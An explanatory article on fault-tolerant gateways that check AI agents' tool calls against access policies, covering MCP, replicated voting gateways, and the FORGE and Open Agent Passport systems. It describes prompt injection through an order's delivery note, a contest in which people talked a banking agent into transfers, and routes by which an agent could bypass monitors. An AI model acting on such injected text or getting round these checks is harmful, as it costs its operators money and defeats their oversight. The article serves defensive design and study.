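# Fault-tolerant gateways that enforce access policies on AI agents' tool calls and outputs

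## What does a gateway do between an AI agent and its tools?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools, such as a database, an email account or a payment service. The model only produces text. When that text is a request to run an operation, the software runs it and adds the result to what the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools. It checks each message against an access policy, the written rules about which requests may pass, and then forwards the message or blocks it.

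Checkpoints like this are older than AI agents. Firewalls have long done similar work at the edge of office networks. In the 2000s, the European research project CRUTIAL designed a gateway for power companies' control networks. The gateway ran on several machines at once so that its rules would hold even after an attacker had taken over some of them. Enforcing rules on agents is harder. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the code in a conventional distributed system fixes in advance which component calls which, whereas an agent works out its steps as it goes. Someone who gives an agent a goal therefore cannot list in advance every operation it will require.

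The discussion below uses the example of an online shop's customer-service agent. The agent may read orders, email the customer whose case it is handling, and issue refunds of up to $500 a day in total across all customers. Customers write in by email, and the agent reads what they send.

### One refund, there and back

Suppose a customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for the $450 back. The model picks the refund tool and fills in the details. What leaves the agent is a tool call, a short structured message along these lines:

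```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order": "12345",
      "amount": 450,
      "reason": "Arrived broken"
    }
  }
}
```

The message holds the name of an operation and the values to run it with. The only explanation for the refund is in the reason field, which the model wrote itself. The example is based on a sample call in the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. It uses the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to tools and data. A real request also carries metadata with the protocol version and the sender's identity and capabilities. MCP has become the common format for such calls. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main developer kits when the project released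 its current revision in July 2026.

MCP divides the work between a client, which is a connector inside the application that runs the model, and a server, which offers the tools. The client first requests a list of tools from the server, with each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. It adds this list to the model's context, the text that the model works from. When the model chooses the refund tool, the client sends the gateway the message above, with a token that identifies the caller. The gateway checks the tool name and arguments against the access policy. The call passes because no refunds have gone out today and $450 is under the limit. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires every server to validate inputs, so the tool server must check them again before it makes the payment and returns a result. The result passes back through the gateway,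 which can inspect it, and the client adds it to the model's context. The model's next step is probably a second tool call to email the customer, which the gateway also checks.

If the shop had already refunded $100 that day, the gateway would have blocked the call and returned an error. Jinno, a developer who tried Amazon's gateway, recorded one such refusal in *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*: "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement". Under MCP, clients should show the model any error that arises while a tool runs, so that the model can correct its arguments and retry. If the client also shows it refusals, the model may respond to the blocked $450 refund by requesting $400 instead.

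The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require tool calls to pass through a gateway. Its *Specification* (2025) states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles and leaves consent and access control to whoever builds on it. Microsoft, which publishes an open-source toolkit for checking tool calls, also says that MCP has no built-in step for checking a call against a rule before it runs. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, which is workable for one refund but much less so for thousands.

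The July 2026 revision made a gateway's work easier in one respect by putting the tool's name in a header outside the message body, so a gateway can sort and authorize calls without opening them. The shop's gateway also needs the amount, because the refund rule depends on it. A server can ask clients to copy an argument into a header too, but only text, true-or-false values and whole numbers qualify, so the shop would have to express refunds in cents. The client, which is on the agent's side, writes both copies, so a gateway that reads only the header relies on the client to have copied the amount correctly, unless a later component compares the two.

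### Protecting the tools from the agent, and the agent from its input

A gateway protects the system behind it by checking that system's incoming and outgoing messages. In a power company's network, the system is control equipment that runs fixed software, and the attacker is outside. With an agent, messages in both directions can be dangerous. Outgoing calls can cost the shop money or expose its customers' data, and incoming messages can change what the agent does next.

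The second danger is that text returned by any tool can affect every later choice of tool, because tool results go back into the model's context, as Podala Narasimha (2026) explains in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*. Models do not reliably separate instructions from data. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material the model reads so that the model will follow them. In the shop, a customer might write in an order's delivery-notes field that support staff have already approved a $480 refund and that the agent should pay it at once. When the agent looks up the order for some ordinary reason, the note enters the context, and the model may act on it. A tool's description can carry hidden instructions in the same way, since the model reads descriptions to decide which tool to use.

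Gateways can check for this. Microsoft's toolkit scans tool descriptions before the model sees them and inspects responses before they return to the agent. But the check on incoming text is much weaker than the check on an outgoing refund, because the gateway can compare a refund amount with a limit, while an injected instruction is ordinary language that the attacker can rephrase at will. And if customers' emails reach the agent without passing through the gateway, the gateway can't inspect them.

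Podala Narasimha therefore assumes that injection will sometimes succeed and that the attacker then chooses every tool and every argument. This is a design rule, and the paper does not measure how well a system built on it performs. If the gateway works, its limit means that an attacker who fully controls the shop's agent can take at most $500 a day in refunds.

The other two permissions are harder to limit this way. Zhou and Zhang treat access to a document and authority to send it on as separate decisions. The shop's agent may read any order and may email the customer concerned. A gateway that checks only the recipient's address would let the agent email one customer's order to another customer.

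### Two meanings of "policy"

The word "policy" has different meanings in security and machine learning. In security, a policy is a set of statements or rules about how something ought to behave, which is roughly the definition in the *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a policy is whatever turns a situation into an action, so a trained model is a policy. A gateway checks the actions of this learned policy against an access policy, which is a text that people write.

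The two meanings of "policy" are easy to confuse. "The agent's policy rules out refunds above $500" could mean that the gateway has a rule against them, or that training and instructions have made large refunds unlikely. Someone can open a file and read the gateway's rule, but no such file exists for the agent's behavior. According to Podala Narasimha, that behavior depends on the model, the prompt and every piece of content that enters the context during the task.

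Writing a rule into the model's instructions does not reliably enforce it. Microsoft tested an agent restrained only by instructions on 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and reported a violation rate of 26.67%. The test was small and Microsoft ran it to show the need for its own toolkit, so the exact figure will not carry over to other models or prompts. Still, a spending limit that fails against some fraction of attackers gives little protection, because an attacker can keep trying.

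Written rules can also be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the rule language that its gateway uses, gives an example that requires refunds to be "$500 or less". The rule that follows permits a refund only when the amount is below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails it. The error is harmless, and anyone who compares the two lines can find it, which is a good argument for having rules in writing.

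Amazon's rule also differs from the shop's because it limits each refund rather than the day's total. Two $450 refunds on the same afternoon would both satisfy Amazon's rule but together exceed a $500 daily limit. The shop's rule is stateful, meaning that whether a call is allowed depends on the calls before it. MCP doesn't keep the running total, since its July 2026 revision abolished sessions and made each request independent. Whatever enforces the limit therefore has to record what the shop has already refunded that day.

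### Deciding and enforcing

The components that check a call can run on different machines. The NIST glossary calls the component that applies the rules to reach a decision the policy decision point, and the component that carries out the decision the policy enforcement point. A policy information point supplies the facts needed for the decision. In the shop, a rule engine would be the decision point, the gateway process that holds the connection to the tools would be the enforcement point, and the record of refunds paid so far today would be the information point. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a similar split, in which the agent's traffic passes through a gateway and a separate engine evaluates each request.

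An attacker needs to corrupt only one of these parts. A corrupt rule engine can approve a refund it should refuse, and the gateway will then forward it. A corrupt gateway can forward the refund without consulting the engine. If someone resets the day's total to zero, even a rule engine that works correctly will approve another $500.

The classical conditions for such a checkpoint come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer. The study was concerned with malicious users who already have legitimate access, a description that also fits an agent after a prompt injection. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that implements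 it must always be invoked, because any program that can skip it becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. It must be tamper-proof, because its decisions are meaningless if someone can alter it. It must also be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson assessed a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, against these conditions. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory, but this check was not always invoked, because most of the operating system ran with it switched off, even while working on a user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism did not solve the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

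The shop's gateway faces the same three tests. The first, now usually called complete mediation, depends mostly on what surrounds the gateway. If the agent can read the payment service's password from a file, it can get around every rule with a short script. Podala Narasimha's design, for agents that manage clusters of servers, gives the agent no network route to the cluster's controls, and only the tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials. To be tamper-proof, the gateway must keep its software, rules and running total out of the agent's reach. The size test favors a simple rule engine over anything that has to interpret language.

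### When the gateway itself fails

Anderson's conditions assume that the hardware works properly or tolerates faults, and the study judged that hardware faults had so far caused few security problems. The assumption is not guaranteed to hold for a gateway on an ordinary networked server, because the server can lose power and an attacker can break into it.

The common remedy is to run the same gateway function on several machines, called replicas. A replica with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more. A replica with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including what an attacker wants. It might approve a $5,000 refund, give different answers to different machines, or behave correctly until the attacker needs it to misbehave. Designers write f for the largest number of faulty replicas that a design can tolerate at once. With f = 1, a gateway built for crash faults keeps answering after one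 replica stops, while a gateway built for Byzantine faults must still reach the right verdict when an attacker controls one.

Adding more machines protects only against crashes. MCP's move to independent requests lets an operator spread calls over many identical tool servers behind an ordinary load balancer, and gateways can run the same way. If one copy crashes, the others handle its calls. But each copy decides alone, so an attacker who controls one of three can approve any call sent to that copy, which is roughly a third of the traffic. A voting gateway forwards a call only after enough copies have independently approved it.

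A design must also specify what happens when the gateway cannot check traffic. The gateway can fail closed, blocking the unchecked calls, or fail open, letting them through. In the shop, failing closed means that customers wait for their money, and failing open means that the $500 limit is not enforced during the outage. One of Podala Narasimha's sample rules includes a setting that makes the cluster fail closed by rejecting any request it could not evaluate. Jinno ran into something similar by accident after attaching a policy engine to an existing gateway. A request for the list of tools returned an error saying that the evaluation had failed, which was different from the message for a refused call. Neither setting helps against a Byzantine fault, because a gateway under an attacker's control does not report that it has failed.

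Can redundancy keep such a gateway trustworthy, so that the shop's $500 limit holds even while an attacker controls some of the machines that enforce it? And is a trustworthy gateway enough when the model behind it can put anything in an email that the rules allow it to send?

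## How does a replicated gateway keep enforcing a policy when some of its machines are compromised?

Researchers at the University of Lisbon developed the CRUTIAL Information Switch, the CRUTIAL project's gateway, between 2007 and 2010. The equipment behind the gateway accepts a message only if it carries a valid cryptographic code, and none of the gateway's machines can obtain that code until enough of them have approved the message. An attacker who takes over one machine can vote for a forbidden command but cannot get the equipment to accept it.

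### The power-grid setting

Control systems for power grids used to run on proprietary equipment with few outside connections. By the time of the project, companies ran them on ordinary PCs and linked them to corporate networks that were connected to the Internet. Engineers did maintenance remotely, and some suppliers kept modem lines to the systems. Bessani, Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *The Crutial Way of Critical Infrastructure Protection*, mention an Internet worm that had entered a nuclear plant's supervision systems through a supplier's modem a few years earlier.

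The firewalls that standard advice placed in front of control networks were themselves software with flaws. For 2005, the US National Vulnerability Database listed nine flaws in commercial firewalls that might allow an intrusion, and it listed 15 for each of the next two years. Much of the equipment behind the firewall had no access control of its own, so an attacker who got into the firewall could send that equipment any command. Companies also could not modify their old controllers and sensors for years, so any new protection had to sit in the network.

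The CRUTIAL design treats the power grid as a collection of local networks, such as those in a substation or a corporate office, and puts a gateway at the edge of each. A company can also put one inside a facility, in front of a single critical machine. The gateway reads the commands inside messages, and its rules can depend on who sent the command and on the state of the grid. One sample rule lets operators from a particular company perform maintenance on a particular device in an emergency.

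### Why a gateway is harder to replicate than a database

A client of a replicated database can compare the replicas' answers. If at most one replica is faulty, any answer that two replicas give must be right, because at least one of the two is not faulty. The client can make this comparison because its software was written to expect several answers.

The machines on either side of a gateway have no software for counting the replicas' votes. Bessani, Sousa and colleagues point out in *A System for Protecting CRUTIAL Things* that a gateway has to be invisible to the protocols that pass through it, so it cannot change them to carry votes. The recipients also have no information about how the gateway works internally. Each replica has its own connection to the protected network, so a compromised replica can send a voltage controller a command identical to one from a correct replica.

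One remedy is to have the recipient count votes. It could wait for copies from f+1 replicas, one more than the number that may be faulty, or require a certificate showing that f+1 replicas approve the message. Bessani and colleagues rejected both options because they would require changes to the end machines. The first would also multiply traffic on the protected network, since every replica would send a copy. They wanted the gateway to count the votes itself and send one message, so the recipient needs a way to tell that the vote took place.

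The researchers did this with IPsec, a set of standard security protocols that most operating systems already supported. One of these protocols adds a message authentication code to each packet. The sender computes this short value from the packet and a secret key. The recipient, which holds the same key, recomputes the code and discards the packet if the two differ. The recipient's control software doesn't have to change, but its operating system must support IPsec. The researchers expected that support to become common in control networks, though a controller too old to modify may never get it.

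If every replica held the secret key, an attacker who compromised one replica could sign anything. Some kinds of digital signature avoid this by giving each machine a share of the key, so that several machines must cooperate to produce a signature. But IPsec's message authentication codes need the whole key in one place.

### One message through the gateway

The researchers therefore put the key in a trusted component, which they call a wormhole. It is a small part of each replica that they assume an attacker cannot corrupt, and it could be a smart card or a tamper-proof circuit board. A private network connects the trusted components of all the replicas. A trusted component may crash, but it never signs a message without the required votes and never reveals the key.

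Suppose a regional control center sends a generator's controller a command to change the generator's voltage, and the gateway has three replicas so that it can tolerate one faulty machine (f = 1).

1. A hub on the outer side copies the message to all three replicas.
2. Each replica checks the message against the access policy on its own.
3. Each replica that approves the message submits it to its trusted component.
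4. The trusted components exchange votes over their private network. Once f+1 replicas have approved the message, here two, they compute the authentication code.
5. One replica, the leader, forwards the message with its code to the controller, which checks the code and carries out the command.

A second hub, on the inner side, copies everything sent to the protected network back to all the replicas, so they can check what the leader forwards. If the leader stops forwarding approved messages, the trusted components elect a new one. Traffic leaving the protected network goes through the same process in the other direction.

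In general the design needs 2f+1 replicas, and the proof takes two lines:

- A forbidden message never gets a code, because f compromised replicas can cast at most f votes and the code requires f+1.
- An allowed message always gets one, because at least f+1 replicas are correct and all of them approve it.

With only 2f replicas, the f compromised machines could withhold their votes, leaving the f correct ones one vote short of the required f+1.

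The proof assumes that all correct replicas reach the same verdict on the same message. They do if the rule is stateless, meaning that the verdict depends only on the message. For a stateful rule such as the shop's daily total, replicas must also agree on which refunds came earlier. General methods for this usually need 3f+1 machines. In *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Veronese, Correia and colleagues reduced this to 2f+1 by adding a simple trusted service.

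The voting gateway also fails closed without any special setting. If too many replicas crash, nobody can collect f+1 votes, so no message gets a code and the equipment accepts nothing.

### Cleaning machines that may be compromised

Voting forces an attacker to break into f+1 machines instead of one. That takes longer, but an attacker who keeps control of each compromised machine will eventually control f+1. In *Intrusion-Tolerant Self-Healing Devices for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues modeled 10,000 hours of unattended operation, a little over a year, and varied the minimum time between failures of a machine from one hour to 1,000 hours. Even at 1,000 hours, an ordinary firewall spent about 90% of the period in a failed state, and a voting gateway spent 70%. With failures every hour, both were down practically all the time.

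The remedy is to restore the replicas to a clean state faster than an attacker can compromise them. In proactive recovery, the replicas take turns being restored. A replica's trusted component cuts the replica's power, replaces its disk contents with a clean copy of the system and restarts it. This happens on a schedule even when nothing looks wrong, because an intruder who is waiting quietly gives no sign. In the model, recovery every ten minutes brought the share of failed time to almost zero across the whole range of intervals between failures. Much of that follows from the inputs, since even the shortest interval was six times as long as the recovery period.

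The trusted component has to run the recovery schedule. If a replica scheduled its own recovery, an attacker who controlled it could slow its clock and delay recovery long enough to compromise other machines. Recovery also should not restore exactly the same system each time, because the attacker could then return through the same flaw. The design therefore picks from a set of prepared systems that can differ in operating system, configuration and passwords.

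A machine that is restarting cannot vote, so the gateway needs spares. If up to k replicas may be recovering while f others are compromised, the gateway needs f+1 more to approve messages, or 2f+k+1 in total (four machines for f = 1 and k = 1). An operator who can tolerate occasional delays can stay with 2f+1. The gateway still enforces the policy, but it stops forwarding whenever a fault and a recovery leave it short of votes. Bessani and colleagues also suggest running all the replicas as virtual machines on one computer to save money, but that gateway no longer survives a hardware failure or a flaw in the software that separates the virtual machines.

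#### Recovering a replica that misbehaves

If replicas restart only on a fixed schedule, a compromised one can flood the protected network with junk or probe the equipment there for software flaws until its turn comes, though it cannot get a forbidden command signed. Reactive recovery lets the other replicas trigger its restart early. *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, by Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how this works.

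A replica reports a detection when another replica has certainly done something wrong, such as putting a message without a valid code on the protected network. It reports a suspicion when there may be an innocent explanation. For example, the leader may have failed to forward several approved messages because of an attacker or because packets were lost in heavy traffic. In both cases, the system acts only after f+1 replicas have reported the same machine. Otherwise, an attacker with one compromised replica could take healthy ones out of service by accusing them.

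If there are f+1 detections, at least one came from a correct replica, so the accused machine is faulty and its recovery starts at once. The gateway can do without that machine because the design already tolerates f faulty ones. If some of the f+1 reports are only suspicions, the accused machine may be healthy, and restarting it while another replica is undergoing periodic recovery could leave too few correct voters. The trusted components therefore reserve spare intervals between periodic recoveries and schedule the suspected machine's recovery in the next free one. In an example from Sousa and colleagues, a suspected replica requests an interval at second 1,999 and is assigned the one that begins at second 2,100.

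### How long an attacker has

The spare intervals lengthen the cycle. Let T_D be the longest time that a recovery can take, and T_P the time between two periodic recoveries of the same replica. Sousa and colleagues set

T_P = ⌈n/k⌉ × (⌈f/k⌉ + 1) × T_D

where n is the number of replicas and the brackets mean rounding up. The first factor is the number of groups that take turns, since k replicas can recover together. The second factor gives each group's turn one interval for its periodic recovery and enough spare intervals to restart f suspected machines.

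In the tests, n was 4, f and k were both 1, and a recovery took at most 150 seconds, so the cycle lasted 4 × 2 × 150 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. A replica compromised at the start of a cycle stays compromised until its next recovery finishes, which can take another 150 seconds. An attacker therefore has up to 22.5 minutes to compromise two replicas and get a forbidden message signed.

The magazine article by Bessani and colleagues gives a shorter figure, less than ten minutes, for what seems to be the same gateway. It multiplies four replicas by 2.5 minutes each, which counts the periodic recoveries but leaves out the spare intervals. The modeling paper applies the ten-minute figure to a gateway with only periodic recovery, where it makes more sense, though adding the time the last recovery takes would give 12.5 minutes. For a gateway with both kinds of recovery, the right number is 22.5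 minutes.

By the same formula, raising f lengthens the recovery cycle. Tolerating two compromised machines while one recovers takes six replicas, and at 150 seconds per recovery the cycle grows from 20 minutes to 45. The attacker has to break into three machines but has more than twice as long to do it. A seventh replica would let the machines recover in pairs and bring the cycle back to 20 minutes. Faster recovery shortens the cycle in every configuration. Bessani and colleagues expected solid-state disks to cut recovery time to under a minute, and at 60 seconds an attacker would have nine minutes against the four-machine gateway.

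Whether any of these windows is short enough depends on the attacker. Bessani and colleagues say that compromising one replica might take days, weeks or months, which fits an attacker who has to find a new flaw. An attacker who already has working attacks for two of the systems in use might need only seconds, and no recovery schedule is fast enough to prevent that.

### What the experiments measured

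Sousa and colleagues tested a prototype on four desktop-class PCs. On each PC, one virtual machine ran the gateway and a more privileged one acted as the trusted component. They recovered replicas 300 times while the gateway was running, and no recovery took longer than 146 seconds. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues reported an average of about 143 seconds in an earlier conference paper on the same system, *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery*. Copying a 1.7-gigabyte disk image and starting the new system took almost all of that time.

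In a test of how the gateway handled a flood from outside, one computer sent it 500 legitimate messages a second, which the researchers considered very high for a control network. Another sent forbidden traffic at up to 100 megabits per second, the full capacity of the line. With little or no flood, the gateway added less than 2 milliseconds of delay, and floods of up to 50 megabits per second made almost no difference. Performance declined gradually between 50 and 70 megabits per second. Above 70, the gateway delivered only about 250 messages a second and the delay rose steeply. Near the maximum, about one run in a hundred also lost between 15% and 21% of the legitimate messages.

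Adding replicas would not have helped here the way it does with load balancing, because every replica in a voting gateway has to examine every message, including the forbidden ones, and the slowest replica needed for a majority limits the gateway's speed. The researchers concluded that a gateway facing floods above 70 megabits per second also needs some other protection.

Recoveries reduced throughput only slightly. With legitimate traffic arriving at 5 megabits per second, throughput never fell below 4.6 during a full recovery cycle. The gateway also kept working when one replica had crashed and another was recovering, because two correct replicas could still vote. With only three machines, it would have stopped whenever one replica was recovering while another was down.

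In one test, a compromised replica began flooding the protected network at 90 megabits per second, 50 seconds into the run. With periodic recovery alone, legitimate throughput fell to about half, reaching a low of 2.45 megabits per second, and the attack continued until the replica's scheduled recovery at 300 seconds. With reactive recovery, the other replicas reported the flood and the trusted component restarted the machine immediately. Throughput dropped to 3.67 megabits per second for one second and then returned to normal.

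That is a strong result, but the attacker was noisy. A quiet attacker would have given the other replicas nothing to report and kept control of the machine until its scheduled recovery. Sousa and colleagues acknowledge that no general method can detect every Byzantine fault, and they expect detection to work mainly against automated attacks such as worms, which do little to conceal their activity.

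The paper that contains the modeling also demonstrates the voting on a simulated generator. When the researchers gave an attacker control of an ordinary firewall, the attacker could set the generator's voltage at will. When they replaced the firewall with three voting replicas and gave the attacker one of them, the controller rejected the attacker's commands because they had no valid code. With control of two replicas, the attacker could produce valid codes and set the voltage again. Adding a fourth machine and periodic recovery stopped an attacker who compromised two replicas in different recovery periods. The researchers emulated the intrusions, so the demonstration confirms the logic of the design but doesn't show how hard the replicas would be to break into.

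### SieveQ and a cheaper first check

Some of the same researchers later addressed the problem that every replica must process all the junk traffic. *An intrusion-tolerant firewall design for protecting SIEM systems* (Garcia, Neves and Bessani, 2013) describes a firewall for the central servers of security monitoring systems, which collect reports from sensors across an organization's network. The firewall splits the work into two stages. The first relies on detecting and recovering faulty machines, and only the second uses replicas that vote.

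*SieveQ* (Garcia, Neves and Bessani, 2018) develops the idea into a message queue, a service through which programs pass messages to one another. Its first layer removes invalid messages early, so fewer reach the voting layer, where each message takes more work to process. A compromised machine in the first layer can lose legitimate messages or let invalid ones through, but the voting machines must still approve anything it passes on. In the CRUTIAL gateway, by contrast, a flood of outside messages reaches the voting machines directly.

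According to Garcia and colleagues, SieveQ withstands corrupted messages from faulty machines better than earlier replicated firewalls. It also handled sixteen times as many security events per second as the monitoring system for the 2012 Summer Olympics had processed, although that system might have been able to handle more. This suggests that voting is fast enough for a busy monitoring service. However, SieveQ is less invisible to programs than the CRUTIAL gateway, because they normally have to be written to use a message queue.

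Some later designs for intrusion-tolerant control systems spread the replicas over several sites, because four replicas in one substation are useless if an attacker cuts the substation's network connection. Combining this with recovery and diverse software takes many more machines and makes the system expensive to build and complicated to run. Diversifying only the most exposed or most critical parts of the system, such as the part that faces the Internet, can reduce the cost.

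### What the guarantee rests on

The two-line proof concerns the number of faulty replicas and does not estimate how likely that number is. It is useful only if breaking into one replica does not make it much easier to break into the next. Four identical machines have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one works on all four within moments. The design therefore calls for different operating systems and passwords on each replica. Sousa and colleagues note that the small number of operating systems for ordinary PCs limits how many replicas there can be. Their prototype fell short of the design. Its disk images differed in details such as passwords and kernel versions, and the researchers could not get it to work with a tool that rearranges memory at each restart to frustrate attackers.

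The design tolerates f compromised replicas but no compromised trusted components, because every trusted component holds the same key. An attacker who extracts the key from one can sign any command without a vote. The attacker could also take the key from any computer on the protected network, since those computers need it to check messages. The researchers treat the compromise of any one of those computers as the loss of the whole network.

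A smart card that only counts votes and computes codes might well deserve this trust, because it would meet Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to test completely. The prototype's trusted component, a full Linux system with 512 megabytes of memory, was too large to meet that requirement. Its private network also shared a physical switch with the protected network, and ordinary Linux could not guarantee the timing that the recovery schedule depends on. These shortcuts are reasonable in a research prototype, but they mean that the experiments measured the design's speed without testing its most important security assumption.

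The access policy also has to be right. All the replicas apply the same rules, so if a rule wrongly allows a command, every correct replica votes for that command and the trusted components sign it. Bessani and colleagues listed deploying, managing and verifying the rules among the problems they had not yet solved.

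## How does a gateway decide on a tool call, and how well does it work?

A single correctly working gateway is enough to show what rules can express, how often they stop attacks, and how often they interfere with ordinary work.

### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule is a list of permitted tools. The shop's list would contain the tools for looking up an order, emailing a customer and issuing a refund. The gateway would block any call to delete a customer's account, whatever its arguments. It would allow a $5,000 refund, because the refund tool is on the list.

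Conditions on arguments are stronger. The shop can require the amount to be at most $500 and the currency to be dollars. The gateway can check both conditions from the call alone, without keeping any records.

Some rules, such as the shop's daily limit, also use records of earlier calls. Another such rule might allow a refund only after the agent has looked up the order.

None of these rules stops the delivery note that claims staff have approved a $480 refund. If the shop has paid no refunds that day, the call uses a permitted tool, stays under the limit and follows an order lookup. The trouble is that the idea of a refund came from the note, and only a rule over provenance can take that into account. For example, once the model has read delivery notes, the shop could require an approval in the staff system before any refund. Datalog, a rule language that began as a way to query databases,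 can express this as follows:

```
ReadNotes(e) :- ToolResult(e, "get_delivery_notes", _).
ReadNotes(e) :- Depends(e, source), ReadNotes(source).

Deny(a) :-
    Actions(a),
    is_tool(a, "issue_refund"),
    order = tool_arg(a, "order"),
    Current(e),
    ReadNotes(e),
    not StaffApproved(order).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". The first line marks every result of the delivery-notes tool. The second passes the mark on to any event that depends on a marked one, through any number of steps. The last rule denies a refund if the message that requested it carries the mark and staff have not approved that order. The example's vocabulary comes from FORGE, a system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*.

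This rule is practical only if the agent reads delivery notes through a separate tool. If every order lookup returned them, every refund would carry the mark and need staff approval. The stronger rules also depend on more records. A tool list needs only the tool's name, but the provenance rule needs every link between the note and the refund, and it fails if the gateway misses one.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching

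*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows a limit that applies to all of these rules. It considers a monitor that watches a program as it runs and stops it when the next step would break a rule. The monitor sees only the current run and cannot predict later steps. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations each happen at a definite point in the run and cannot be undone by anything that follows.

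The daily limit is a safety property because any run that breaks it contains a particular refund that takes the total over $500, and the gateway can block that refund. Gateways usually let the agent continue after a blocked call, whereas Schneider's monitor ends the run. Either approach works for a safety property, since a blocked refund does not count toward the total.

"Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property. The agent could always pay later, so the monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken. A deadline would let the monitor detect a missed refund, but blocking calls still would not produce a payment. An agent that does nothing breaks none of the shop's limits, so a test of a gateway also has to count the tasks that the agent leaves undone.

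Secrecy falls outside Schneider's limit for a different reason. Suppose an email to one customer must reveal nothing about another customer's order. To check this, the monitor would have to compare the run with one in which the other order was different, but it observes only one run. It can instead enforce a provenance rule that blocks any email that depends on another customer's order. This rule will also block harmless emails that the model would have written identically without seeing the other order.

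### Open Agent Passport and limits on single calls

Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke (2026) describes in *Before the Tool Call*, relies mainly on tool lists and conditions on arguments. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the software and ran the tests of it.

Each agent has a signed file, its passport, that lists its permissions and limits. Before any tool runs, a hook in the agent's software sends the call to a policy engine and waits for a decision. The published rules for refunds deny a call if the amount exceeds the limit for one transaction, or if the currency or the reason is not on an approved list. The engine also denies a call if the passport has expired or if no policy covers the tool. It evaluates each call separately, so several small transfers could add up to more than the agent should spend. Uchibeke acknowledges this limitation, and a draft of the next version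 adds running totals.

APort tested the system with a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. By March 2026 the contest had produced 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions. At the easiest level, where the policy accepted any recipient and set high limits, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest level, which had a restrictive policy and a $5,000 prize, none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

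The two levels permit different things, so the difference between their results does not measure how well the engine works. At the easiest level, the engine allowed 581 of the 586 attempts that reached it, and success mostly meant persuading the model to request a transfer that the rules accepted. The paper describes the hardest level inconsistently, first as having no capabilities and a $0 limit, and elsewhere as allowing transfers to listed recipients within set limits. Under the first description, no transfer could have succeeded. Uchibeke also reports no test with legitimate transfers, so it is unknown how many the strict policy would have refused.

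Zero successes in 879 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 0.34%, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes independent attempts, and repeated attempts by the same person are not independent. The uncertainty matters little when the gateway compares an amount with a limit, since that gives the same result every time, but it matters more for faults around the comparison, such as a hook that sometimes fails to run.

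The contest does give good evidence that persuading the model has no effect on the engine, which takes no part in the conversation. In multiple sessions, participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the engine refused it because the amount or the recipient was outside the limits.

### FORGE and rules over provenance

FORGE keeps the records that a provenance rule needs. It wraps the points where an agent's software calls a model, runs a tool or sends a web request. Each wrapper records an event and links it to the events that fed into it. FORGE treats a model's message as dependent on everything in the model's context, because nobody can tell which parts the model used. The extra links can cause some calls to be blocked unnecessarily, but omitting a real dependency could let a forbidden call through.

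When the agent proposes a call, FORGE handles it as follows:

1. The wrapper suspends the call and sends it to the monitor with the agent's credentials.
2. The monitor verifies the credentials and waits until its records include everything that led to the call.
3. It collects the facts about the call, the caller and the history, and runs the Datalog rules on them.
4. If the rules derive a denial, the monitor blocks the call and returns an explanation to the agent. If they derive only a permission, the tool runs. If they derive neither, the operator's default applies.

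The wait in the second step matters when several agents work at once, because a check that ran too early could miss the delivery note. In the third step, Datalog has an advantage over an ordinary programming language because its rules always finish running and give a single answer.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a call never runs if the rules derive a denial for it, assuming that every relevant call passes through the monitor and that the recorded facts are correct. The first assumption is hard to meet because the wrappers sit inside the agent's own software, and code that opens a network connection directly can bypass them. An operator could close that gap as Podala Narasimha proposes, by giving the agent no network route to the tools and no credentials. FORGE can help because it can add the credentials to a web request itself after approving the request. The second assumption is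 a general weakness of checks on history, which, as Zhou and Zhang note, enforce a dependency between calls only when the monitor observes it.

FORGE's developers tested it themselves. Their test closest to the shop example used τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow hundreds of lines of company rules. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times per task. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, but Gemini's airline score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

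Blocking calls can help an agent finish its work. The benchmark checks the state of the company's database at the end of the conversation, so a booking that breaks the rules usually counts as a failed task. When FORGE blocks the booking and explains why, the agent gets another chance to find the right action.

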